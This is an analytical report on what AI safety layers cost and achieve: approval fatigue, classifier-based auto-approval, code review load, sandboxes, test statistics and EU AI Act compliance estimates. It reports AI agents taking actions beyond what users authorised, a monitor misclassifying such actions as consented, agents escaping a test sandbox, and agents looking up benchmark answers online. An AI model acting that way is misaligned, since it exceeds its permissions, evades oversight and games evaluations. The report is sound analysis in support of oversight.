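The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the two may tend to miss the same commands.

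The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer responsible for a live customer database would probably read requests more carefully. Each tester saw only one dangerous command. About 17% caught it when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, but the two groups were different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start.

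Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn the checks off. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or set Claude Code to stop requesting approval for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Users who stop approving each step may still supervise the work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often. They may have been watching for signs of trouble instead of reading every request.

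### Automated approval

Anthropic's response was "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. A fast filter first gives a yes or no without reasoning. If it flags the action, the same model looks again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on real and invented actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Invented data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
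| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared files after a vague request to tidy up. The second stage removed nearly all the false stops but let more overeager actions through. Because there were only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to.

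If false stops were independent, a rate of 0.4% per action would cause at least one in 18% of harmless 50-action tasks. Most of these stops would cause little disruption, because Claude receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. Auto mode returns to asking a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks but that only about 7% of chats are interrupted.

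Whether auto mode makes users safer depends on how carefully they read approval requests before. Anthropic says auto mode is a great improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. Its later evidence concerns typical users. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

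BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with much less favourable results. Across 128 scenarios that varied the possible damage, auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). The results imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project without a check, because reading changes nothing and developers can undo edits. The test used an older model and its scenarios weren't a sample of ordinary work, but it shows that the miss rate can be far above 17% in unfavourable conditions.

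The gain in capacity seems large. In auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic also says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), but the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt it. Somebody may also have to review the extra pull requests before they go into the product.

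### When code arrives faster than reviewers can read it

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers had been writing an average of 21.2 pull requests a month, and by April 2026 they were writing 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for the whole increase, since the researchers' main estimate of its effect, which allows for company-wide changes, is a 1.46-fold increase.

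The company accepted nearly the same share of pull requests as before. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, though it drifted from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Review changed much more:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier in the study | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
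| A person's approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

The total amount of human review increased, even though the share of pull requests that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so people commented on about two-thirds more of them than before (3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7). But the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11 ≈ 9).

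Delays also grew. Among pull requests that received written comments from a person, the slowest tenth at first took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to the end of review. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more pull requests skipped this kind of review.

We would expect these results if review were a bottleneck. In the queue model, reviewers who are busy 60% of the time can't absorb twice the work, and the company shifted much of it to automated tools. But the study doesn't show how much output human review prevented. Output per developer doubled during that shift, so nobody observed what would have happened if the company had kept the old level of human review. The evidence on review times is also observational, and the researchers regard this company as an unusually favourable case because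 it put no limit on spending on AI tools.

The study also does not show that the lost review was unnecessary. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once approval has become more lenient, and counting reversals misses many defects, security incidents and later maintenance problems. The old reviews may have caught little, in which case the company freed its reviewers' time with little loss, or the damage may not have appeared yet.

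A broader but less careful comparison also found longer delays. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer and they recorded 9% more bugs. They completed only 21% more tasks, so the rise in pull requests probably overstates the gain in delivered capacity.

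Some companies have responded by giving up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction to AI agents at the software company StrongDM that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Others in the debate want people involved and accountable at every step. The experience of He and colleagues' company suggests that this second policy will produce more silent approvals unless there are many more reviewers.

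### How much work still involves people

Outside programming, most available figures are analyst firms' estimates. Menninger told ITPro that ISG's research suggests 90% of AI-enabled work still involves people and only 13% will be fully autonomous by the end of 2027. The 90% includes work that people do with AI's help, so it doesn't measure how much time people spend on approvals.

In the ISG briefing *Using AI Is Using It Wrong*, Bakker and Absher (2026) expect organisations with the most mature use of AI to increase their share of fully autonomous tasks from 10% to 17% by the end of 2027. If ISG's general figure means that 10% of work is done without people, these organisations are no more autonomous today than the average. The two figures may use different definitions, and neither publication gives the number of organisations its figure is based on. HFS Research, another analyst firm,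 uses a different measure and estimates that 7% of enterprises operate with high autonomy in critical workflows.

Bakker and Absher call the problem a "validation bottleneck". Companies that provide AI services told ISG that they were limited more by clients' ability to review outputs than by AI's ability to produce them, and that clients rarely wanted to hire more reviewers. This testimony is useful, but the providers have an obvious interest in blaming their clients.

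### Ways to review less

Based on the queue calculation, a company may be able to shorten review times a lot by exempting a few cases. If the insurer's handler receives 11.5 cases an hour and the company sets a risk threshold that exempts the least risky fifth, her load falls to 9.2 an hour and the average time in review drops from 120 minutes to about 21. Menninger told ITPro that such thresholds seem to be among the most successful ways to manage cost and risk.

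Review by risk level works only if the company can recognise risky cases in advance. A forger who learns that the insurer doesn't review payments below £1,500 will ask for £1,490. The rule may also overlook a type of harm. For example, auto mode lets an agent edit project files without review because developers can undo the edits.

If the insurer reviews a random 10% of its small claims, even a forger who knows the rule can't choose a claim that is sure to escape review. Sampling is more useful for finding repeated mistakes than for stopping a single one. A single error has a 90% chance of escaping review, but if the agent makes the same visible error on 20 claims, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰).

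Suppose the insurer pays first and reviews every claim afterwards. Customers no longer wait, but the reviewers have as much work as before, and if they can't keep up, the backlog is easier to ignore. Mistakes also continue until somebody finds them. If the agent settles 980 claims a day and a faulty rule affects 2% of them, a three-day delay in review results in about 59 wrong decisions.

Later review is much safer if the company can still reverse the action. The insurer could hold each payment for 24 hours, and programmers can restore an earlier version of their code. This limits the harm from a mistake but doesn't make mistakes less likely. Someone still has to notice the mistake in time, and some actions that seem reversible aren't. For example, if the insurer sends a file to the wrong customer and she reads it, deleting the file doesn't undo the disclosure.

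Narrower permissions avoid many approval requests by making some dangerous actions impossible. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that confines Claude Code to chosen folders and approved internet servers. Claude Code can work within those limits without asking, and Anthropic found that this reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. A user might be more likely to read 16 requests than 100.

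The sandbox needs limits on both servers and folders. Without the limit on servers, a hijacked agent could send out stolen passwords, and without the limit on folders, it could change system files and escape. Even with both, the agent can still do damage inside the sandbox, such as ruining the project it is working on. Sandboxes can also fail. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic adds that sandboxes take a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability the agent needs. Limits that are too narrow also block legitimate work, as a filter does.

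### Mandatory review where harm is irreversible

None of these remedies is enough for an action that could do severe and permanent damage. Sampling would let most such actions through without review, and a later review would come too late to prevent the damage. The company can keep the agent from taking the action, but if the job requires it, a person should approve it first.

Suppose the agent sometimes needs to delete old customer records, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting the wrong ones and causing a permanent loss of £2 million. The expected loss is £200 per deletion, so a £12 review is worthwhile if the reviewer catches at least 6% of such mistakes. A reviewer who catches half of them saves the insurer £100 per deletion on average. At the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, she saves £27, but at the 5% rate of testers who had already seen 50 requests, she saves only £10, which is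 less than the review costs.

The argument for mandatory review therefore also supports requiring it rarely. If requests for permanent deletion reach the handler once an hour and she has no other cases, the average time from request to decision is about five and a half minutes, hardly longer than the review itself. The insurer could occasionally plant an obviously wrong deletion request, as in Anthropic's experiment, to check whether she is still reading the requests.

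Some urgent actions can't wait even that long. Software that defends a network may need to isolate a compromised machine within seconds. It can do this before staff review the decision, because they can reconnect the machine later. Wiping the machine should require approval first, since it may destroy the only copy of someone's work.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. It also designed auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords outside the company. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Iannopollo says in ITPro that people should concentrate on approving high-risk uses and should have full authority to shut down an agent or an entire workflow. Without that authority, a reviewer could spot a disastrous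 deletion but be unable to prevent it.

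## Testing, red-teaming and compliance

A reviewer with full authority can stop a disastrous deletion, but she sees one request at a time and can't tell the insurer how often the agent will make the same mistake. Testing can estimate that rate before the mistake reaches a customer. The insurer pays for testing before launch and again whenever an important part of the system changes.

### Why testing grows

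Suppose the insurer's agent can run on two models, a main one and a fallback, with three versions of its instructions, four sets of tools and five customer languages. That makes 120 combinations. At 300 tests for each, every release needs 36,000 tests, and monthly releases need 432,000 a year. A sixth language would add 7,200 tests to every release. This growth comes from the system doing more, not from adding checks on other checks, so it isn't reflexive regress.

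The insurer can skip most of these tests because many faults involve only one or two settings. A tool might misread dates in Korean letters, for example. Twenty well-chosen combinations cover every pair of settings, which reduces the work to 6,000 tests per release. The insurer would probably miss a fault that appears only when three particular settings occur together, so it might also test the combinations that handle the most money.

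An insurer's test results describe the model it tested, but if it rents that model, the supplier can change it at any time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which compared AI agents under standard conditions, found that some providers replace a model with another version at the same online address without notice. Services that resell access to many models may also supply compressed versions under the original name.

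The insurer may therefore need a retest without knowing it. A small weekly test could help detect this. If an update makes the agent fail 3% of the time on a task it used to handle perfectly, 100 runs of that task have a 95% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). If the new failure rate is only 0.5%, the chance drops to 39%.

### How many clean tests are enough?

If an agent fails in a share p of cases, the probability that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean tests, at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5%:

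(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table shows how long the insurer's agent takes to settle the same number of real claims, at 980 a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time to settle as many real claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
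| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 8 years |

Even an agent that meets the standard may not pass. An agent that fails once in 20,000 cases has half the failure rate the third row allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the insurer would need about 47,000 tests with one failure to support the same claim.

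The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the agent's real cases. Testing 300 rewordings of each of 100 invoices gives 30,000 results, but they may reveal little more than the original 100 would. Forgers make the problem worse because they choose what to submit. Once they find a kind of forged invoice that the agent accepts, they will send more like it, and a failure that was very rare in testing can become common.

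Red-teamers deliberately look for such invoices, and may find in an afternoon a weakness that random testing would almost never reveal. But the number of weaknesses they find depends on their skill and persistence, so the insurer can't use it to estimate how often the agent will fail in ordinary use. The insurer needs both kinds of test, even if one finds no weaknesses.

Real claims can provide some of the evidence. The insurer could start by limiting the agent to small, reversible payments. It would then learn about as much from a month of claims as from 30,000 tests, provided it notices the mistakes. This approach wouldn't be acceptable for permanent deletions, and the insurer couldn't realistically run the three million tests needed to show that disastrous deletions happen less than once in a million cases. It would have to restrict what the agent can delete.

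### The price of a test

Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The computing cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. At that price, 30,000 tests would cost about $55,000, and the 432,000 annual tests in the insurer example would cost about $795,000. Testing only the 20 chosen combinations would cost about $132,000 a year.

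These averages hide large differences between models. At the time, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The $40,000 excludes the engineers' time. Before Kapoor and colleagues built their shared testing system, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of the tokens models used on three benchmarks. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the newest models were larger and wrote out more reasoning. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much of it, the total cost rises tenfold.

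The range of 3 to 18 is uncertain because only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark fell within the period, but it suggests how much an insurer's choice of model could affect the cost of testing. If a set of tests costs $1,000 today, repeating it next year might cost $100 to $200 on a model of the same quality, or $3,000 to $18,000 on the best new model. Using the best new model would also make the agent's ordinary work more expensive, so testing wouldn't necessarily take a larger share of the insurer's budget.

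All these prices are for capability tests, which measure how well a system does its job. Safety tests measure whether it causes harm, including when someone tries to make it do so. The same run can serve both purposes. When Kapoor and colleagues had a language model read their logs, they found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. That would count as an ordinary failure in a capability score, but a customer would consider it much worse than getting no booking.

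Few prices for safety testing are public, and the most specific ones are old assumptions. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, assumed that a penetration test costs €5,000 to €10,000 and an outside red team about €200 an hour. They budgeted €5,000 for 30 hours of red-teaming, although the total at that rate is €6,000.

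The computing for a safety test can be cheap. The model that audited an online retailer's marketing agent in 2026 cost about 14 cents per 50-step task. Expert judgement costs far more. Having a red-teamer at €200 an hour spend five minutes on each of 30,000 answers would cost €500,000. A company would therefore compare an AI judge's verdicts with people's on a sample, then use the AI judge for most answers.

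The cost of testing also affects who can check a developer's claims. Gundlach and colleagues warn that it can exclude small academic groups, and that the private firms that can afford to test many models share only part of their data.

### Where the 17% came from

Compliance adds further costs because a company has to show others that it has done the testing. The best-known estimate, from a study by Renda and colleagues, is that the EU's AI Act would add 17% to the cost of an AI system. Researchers at the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consulting firms prepared the study for the European Commission while the Act was still a proposal. The Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide school admissions.

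Renda and colleagues imagined an average system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the activities each of five planned requirements would involve, estimated how long these would take, priced that time at €32 an hour, and added the cost of extra staff and outside services.

| Requirement | Estimated cost | Share of development cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | €2,763 | 1.6% |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | 2.6% |
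| Information for users | €3,627 | 2.1% |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | 4.6% |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | 6.3% |
| Total | €29,277 | 17.2% |

The total applies to a company that does none of this work already. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and growing experience to reduce it to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025. For this rough adjustment, they assumed that companies could avoid at most half of the cost, and estimated how prepared each industry was from how intensively it used data.

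The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out most legal and consulting fees, and an outside certificate would add €16,800 to €23,000, or 10 to 14% of the development cost. At one workshop, most of the experts thought the assumed €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. Doubling the labour costs, including those for extra staff, would raise the total from €29,277 to about €53,000, or 31% of the development cost.

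It isn't clear how often a company would have to pay, either. Renda and colleagues call the €29,277 an annual cost but compare it with a one-time development cost. If the full amount recurred for five years, the total would come to 86% of the development cost. Some of the work, such as learning the rules, would presumably take less time after the first year.

### From 17% to €31 billion

Many people repeated the percentage without its conditions. For example, the headline of DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* applies it to "total AI investment costs". Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also predicted that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* describes as a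 US lobbyist.

The study's researchers replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that they suspected Mueller had multiplied a high forecast of all European AI investment by 17%. Their suspicion fits the figures, since 17.2% of the study's higher forecast for 2021 to 2025 is €31.3 billion. The other rows below are sums of the study's annual estimates for the same years.

| Assumptions | EU cost, 2021–2025 |
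| --- | --- |
| Every AI system pays, and companies do none of the work already | €31.3 billion |
| Every AI system pays, with an allowance for existing practice | €24.2 billion |
| Only 10% of systems pay, with the same allowance | €2.4 billion |
| As in the previous row, plus outside certification | €4.4 billion |

Most of the difference comes from the assumption that 10% of systems are high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15%. Mueller argued that more than a third of the economy's non-financial sectors were high-risk, but CEPS pointed out that the proposal covers particular uses of AI within those sectors. A school could use AI to plan its timetable without falling under the rules for systems that assess students. Even if 35% of systems were high-risk, the cost before certification would be about €8.5 billion, well below €31 billion.

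CEPS's objection to Mueller's figure for small firms is weaker. Mueller wrote that a small firm could pay up to €400,000 for a high-risk system. CEPS replied that he had probably added the highest set-up cost, €330,000, to €71,400 for annual maintenance. But the study itself adds set-up and maintenance costs, and gives a first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees and no quality management system (a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products). Mueller's figure is therefore the top of that range. He was wrong, however, to apply it to a typical firm that "deploys" such a system, because the quality management requirement covers only firms that provide one.

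The same total reappeared in March 2026 in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). Bonefeld-Dahl heads the industry association DIGITALEUROPE and argues that makers of machinery and medical devices already struggle with the cost of existing rules. That may well be true, but the €31 billion figure has the faults that CEPS described in 2021 unless it comes from a new calculation.

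Later analyses measured compliance costs against different baselines. Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Act*, reworked the method for small firms and included a scenario that used the value of research and development instead of AI's market value. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) calculated compliance costs as a percentage of total investment in general-purpose models.

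The percentage depends heavily on which system's price is used. A compliance cost of €29,277 would be 59% of the price of a €50,000 tool but only 0.03% of the price of a €100 million model. The two would not really cost the same to bring into compliance, but a percentage calculated for one is almost useless for estimating the other. All these figures are also forecasts, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet and nobody can measure what companies spend to comply with them.

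### The new timetable

The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The law firm Cobalt lists the new dates:

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
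| Transparency, including the marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Mostly unchanged |

The delay came too late to help companies that had prepared on time, because they had already done much of the work. Companies that had waited gained up to 16 months. ACT, a trade association, welcomes the law in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) for addressing several concerns of small companies, but says that gaps remain.

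Postponing a cost doesn't reduce it much. At 5% interest, paying €29,277 sixteen months later saves about €1,800. Companies may benefit more from having time to apply the technical standards that explain how to meet the law. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, estimated that implementing one standard takes 6 to 12 months. European standards bodies were considering about 35 at the time. A company could work on several at once and wouldn't need them all, but a small firm with one compliance officer would still have had trouble meeting the old deadline.

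### Why small firms pay more

A company pays some compliance costs once and others for each system. If F is the fixed cost and c the extra cost per system, a company with n systems pays, for each one,

F / n + c

Renda and colleagues' figures for a firm with 100 employees and no quality management system imply that the fixed cost F is between €251,400 and €363,950 in the first year, including maintenance. The extra cost c for each system is between €13,000 and €37,500. The firm therefore pays €264,400 to €401,450 if it has one system, and about €38,000 to €74,000 per system if it has ten.

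The size of the firm also matters. Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most set-up costs are unavoidable and that the other half rises with the number of employees. Their formula gives these first-year costs for one system:

| Employees | Total cost | Cost per employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | €177,000–€252,000 | €17,700–€25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–€319,000 | €4,300–€6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–€401,000 | €2,600–€4,000 |

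A firm with a tenth of the staff pays about two-thirds as much. These totals include €62,400 for a full-time employee to maintain the system, but a ten-person firm would probably hire a part-time contractor instead. The totals are also based largely on one expert's experience with medical devices, although six of the eleven people who answered a workshop survey thought his figures were the most realistic.

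Firms that already have suitable procedures pay less. For a firm of 50 people, upgrading an existing quality system, maintaining it and bringing one product to market would cost €159,000 to €202,000 in the first year, compared with €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm without such a system. Workshop participants suggested that small firms share platforms to split the cost, and pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing for small firms.

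Some firms told the researchers that they might avoid regulated uses of AI altogether. This would lower the recorded cost of compliance, because a product that nobody builds needs no tests or paperwork, but its absence could be a serious loss to a hospital or school that wanted it. But if a firm stays out because it can't show that its system is safe, the rule may be working as intended.

### Does late governance delay projects?

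Companies impose some of these burdens on themselves. Menninger of ISG argues that adding controls late can delay a project by months. In ISG's research, Menninger told ITPro, about a third of 1,200 AI use cases had reached production, twice the share of a year earlier. *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (Jones, 2025) gives the figure as 31%, apparently from the same research.

The projects weren't typical. *Everyone Has a Pilot and a Copilot* (Bakker, 2025) reports that ISG asked 400 large enterprises about their three best-funded AI pilots. A small company with a cheap tool for answering emails might have a very different experience.

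The figures also don't separate governance from other causes of delay. To do that, ISG would have to compare projects that introduced controls early with similar ones that introduced them late. Another obstacle, according to Jones, is that some companies spend years trying to organise all their data before they start using AI. Bakker found that the projects in production had quickly discovered what worked and had spent modestly. Difficult projects may therefore take longer and also need more governance, even if governance causes little of the delay. Some of the unfinished pilots should never reach production, because they showed that the idea didn't work.

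Menninger expects finishing a project to take more than a year and to cost, on average, twice what the company has already spent. ITPro treats governance as only one part of that cost and time. Iannopollo of Forrester plausibly argues that controls can still cause delays because manual checks don't scale. A committee that spends two hours on each project needs 200 hours for a hundred projects. She recommends assessing risks early and automating routine controls so that the committee has time for the risky projects.

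The research firm Gartner forecasts that companies will spend $462 million on AI governance platforms in 2027, up 68% from the $275 million it expects for 2026, according to ITPro. The increase could reflect more overhead for each AI system, but spending would also rise if companies used more systems or replaced manual checks with software.

### When procedure stops protecting

A procedure can also continue after it has stopped making anything safer. Research from outside AI offers some evidence on how this happens.

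In *Safety Clutter* (2018), Rae, Provan and colleagues studied the procedures, documents and roles that accumulate in workplaces in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. They say this clutter forms when organisations duplicate an activity, extend it to work it wasn't intended for, or specify it in more detail than the risk requires. Organisations also find it easier to add a safety activity than to remove one, since a manager who removes a form may be blamed for the next accident.

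The insurer could easily do all of these things. Its security, legal and risk teams might each ask for the same description of the agent's data in a different format. After a problem with a recruitment tool, managers might require every AI system to be tested for hiring bias, including one that only reads roofers' invoices. Someone might turn a useful one-page record of changes into a 40-page template that staff fill in by copying the previous version.

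Clutter can reduce safety as well as capacity. A warning about a new kind of forgery is easy to miss on page 31 of a template, and staff who are busy completing the template have less time to investigate suspicious claims. Rae and colleagues explain how clutter arises but don't measure how many accidents it causes. An activity that seems useless to the people doing it may still prevent something rare, so the insurer should look at what a check has caught before removing it. It could suspend a low-risk check in one department for a few months and compare the results with those of another department.

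The *Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Smith and colleagues, 2019), a large survey of software teams, offers more direct evidence about approval. Organisations that required someone outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, to approve software changes were 2.6 times as likely to be among the lowest performers. The researchers found no evidence that more formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

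The first result follows partly from how performance was measured. Forsgren and colleagues included the time from writing a change to releasing it, so an approval step that takes time will tend to lower the score. The second result is more relevant to safety, because outside approval should at least reduce failures. But the survey relies on people's reports about their own organisations, and companies may introduce approval boards because their software is unreliable. A board could then be reducing failures even if its company still has as many failed changes as others.

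Approval can also change what teams release. If a board meets once a week, a change finished at a random time waits three and a half days on average. The team may then release ten changes together and have ten possible causes to investigate if something breaks. An urgent security fix would also wait, unless the company has a separate procedure for it.

The result may not apply fully to AI. Software teams can often restore the previous version within minutes, and their automated tests can check most of what a small change does. But a new model may behave differently in thousands of situations its developers didn't think to test, and an outside evaluator could find some of them. The survey is stronger evidence against review by a committee that reads a description of each change than against testing by independent experts.

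### Tests and records that pay for themselves

Charging the full cost of testing to one release can make it look much more expensive than it is. Suppose the insurer spends £20,000 on building a set of tests and £2,000 each time it runs them. Over ten releases, testing costs £4,000 per release, compared with £22,000 if the insurer built new tests each time. At £4,000, testing a release pays for itself if it prevents three wrongful payments of £1,500 each. The same tests can also help the insurer decide whether to switch to a cheaper model.

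Companies can share controls between systems too. MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails* describes research by Thorogood, Reynolds and Gill, who interviewed 48 leaders at 28 organisations. They concluded that a company can't sustain separate controls for every AI application, and they recommend shared platforms for data, models and agents, with testing, access rules and logging built in. New applications can then use existing controls, which the researchers say speeds up both development and compliance. Interviews with leaders can't establish how much time this saves, but the reasoning matches the formula for small firms, since the fixed cost is spread over more systems.

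Records can also reveal faults in the tests. Kapoor and colleagues discovered from their logs that one agent's setup contained leaked test data, which invalidated its results. By then they had spent a significant amount running it, so reading the logs of a small trial first could have saved money. Without the logs, they might have published the results and misled anyone choosing an agent.

Tests lose value as they become familiar, so they can't be reused indefinitely. Some of the agents in Kapoor and colleagues' study searched for the benchmark online and looked up the answers instead of doing the tasks. An insurer that keeps its tests private avoids that problem. But its staff will still adjust the agent until it passes them, and after a few years a pass may mean only that the agent can recognise the forgeries in the test. The insurer therefore has to keep adding newly discovered forgeries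 and hide some forgeries from the people improving the agent.

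## Measuring the net effect of safety layers

An insurer can use hidden forgeries to find out how many mistakes its agent makes, but not whether the layers that catch those mistakes are worth the capacity they use. To find that out, a company has to run the system with a layer on and with it off, and should keep the model, instructions, tools and cases the same. If the version without the layer also ran on a newer model, nobody could tell which change made the difference.

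The company needs to test both versions on a realistic mix of legitimate and harmful cases. It then compares how much work each version completes correctly, how long it takes, what it costs (including the time of any staff who step in) and how much harm gets through.

### A ledger for two layers

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a day. Each completed request saves $4 of staff time. The agent sometimes pays the wrong customer or refunds far too much, and these mistakes cost $2.50 per request, averaged over all requests. Without safety layers, the agent is worth a net $1,500 a day.

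The shop adds a layer that costs $0.20 per request, wrongly blocks 3% of requests and prevents 80% of the harm. Later it adds a second layer that costs the same per request and wrongly blocks the same share of requests, but prevents only 20% of the harm that the first lets through.

| Per day | No layer | First layer | Both layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests completed | 1,000 | 970 | 941 |
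| Value of completed requests | $4,000 | $3,880 | $3,764 |
| Cost of running the layers | $0 | $200 | $400 |
| Harm that gets through | $2,500 | $500 | $400 |
| Net value | $1,500 | $3,180 | $2,964 |

Let h be the expected harm per request without the layer, s the share of it that the layer prevents, c the layer's cost per request, b the share of requests it wrongly blocks, and v the value of a completed request. The layer pays for itself when

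s × h > c + b × v

For the first layer, the right-hand side is $0.20 + $0.12, or $0.32. Dividing by 0.8 gives a break-even harm of $0.40 per request, so the shop's estimate of $2.50 could be six times too high and the layer would still be worth having. The second layer prevents only 4% of the original harm and would break even if that harm were about $7.91 per request.

The second layer may be as accurate as the first and still add little because both miss many of the same problems, so the shop has to test it with the first layer switched on.

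The shop can't use refusal rates or spending to decide which layer to keep. Both layers block 3% of the requests that reach them and cost $200 a day, yet one adds $1,680 and the other takes away $216. Latency is no better as a guide, because its effect depends on whether the shop has spare capacity. If a layer makes each request take 10% longer, a shop whose agent sits idle half the night loses nothing, but a shop with a permanent backlog completes about 91 fewer requests a day, which would have been worth $364 before subtracting any harm.

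The answer also depends on what would happen without the layer. Suppose the expected harm is only $0.20 per request. The agent is then worth $3,800 a day with no layer and $3,640 with the first one, so the layer reduces its value by $160 a day. But if the shop's board won't allow the agent to run without the layer, the alternative is no agent, and the layer adds the full $3,640.

A company may also leave out harm to other people. If customers bore $2.20 of the $2.50, a shop that counted only its own losses would put the harm at $0.30, below the break-even point. It would then remove a layer that gains $1,680 a day when everyone's losses count.

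### Why the benefits are harder to see

Suppose the shop runs an A/B test, randomly sending half its requests through the agent with the first layer and half through the agent without it. By the end of the first day, the layer has wrongly blocked about 15 requests. If the agent without the layer makes a $500 mistake once in every 200 requests, it has made two or three mistakes by then and will take 40 days to make 100.

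The same average of $2.50 could come from a single $2.5 million mistake in every million requests, which the shop would expect once every 2.7 years. Even a long A/B test would almost certainly show the layer's costs and none of its benefits, and a manager who trusted the result would switch the layer off.

When the possible harm is that serious, the shop shouldn't leave real requests unprotected. It can instead test the layer on a separate copy of the system, using planted requests that are known to cause mistakes. If the layer stops 80 out of 100, its true rate is plausibly between 71% and 87%, and at $2.50 of harm per request it pays for itself anywhere in that range. The least reliable figure is usually the estimate of harm. If the true harm were $0.25 per request, a tenth of the estimate, the layer would lose $120 a day.

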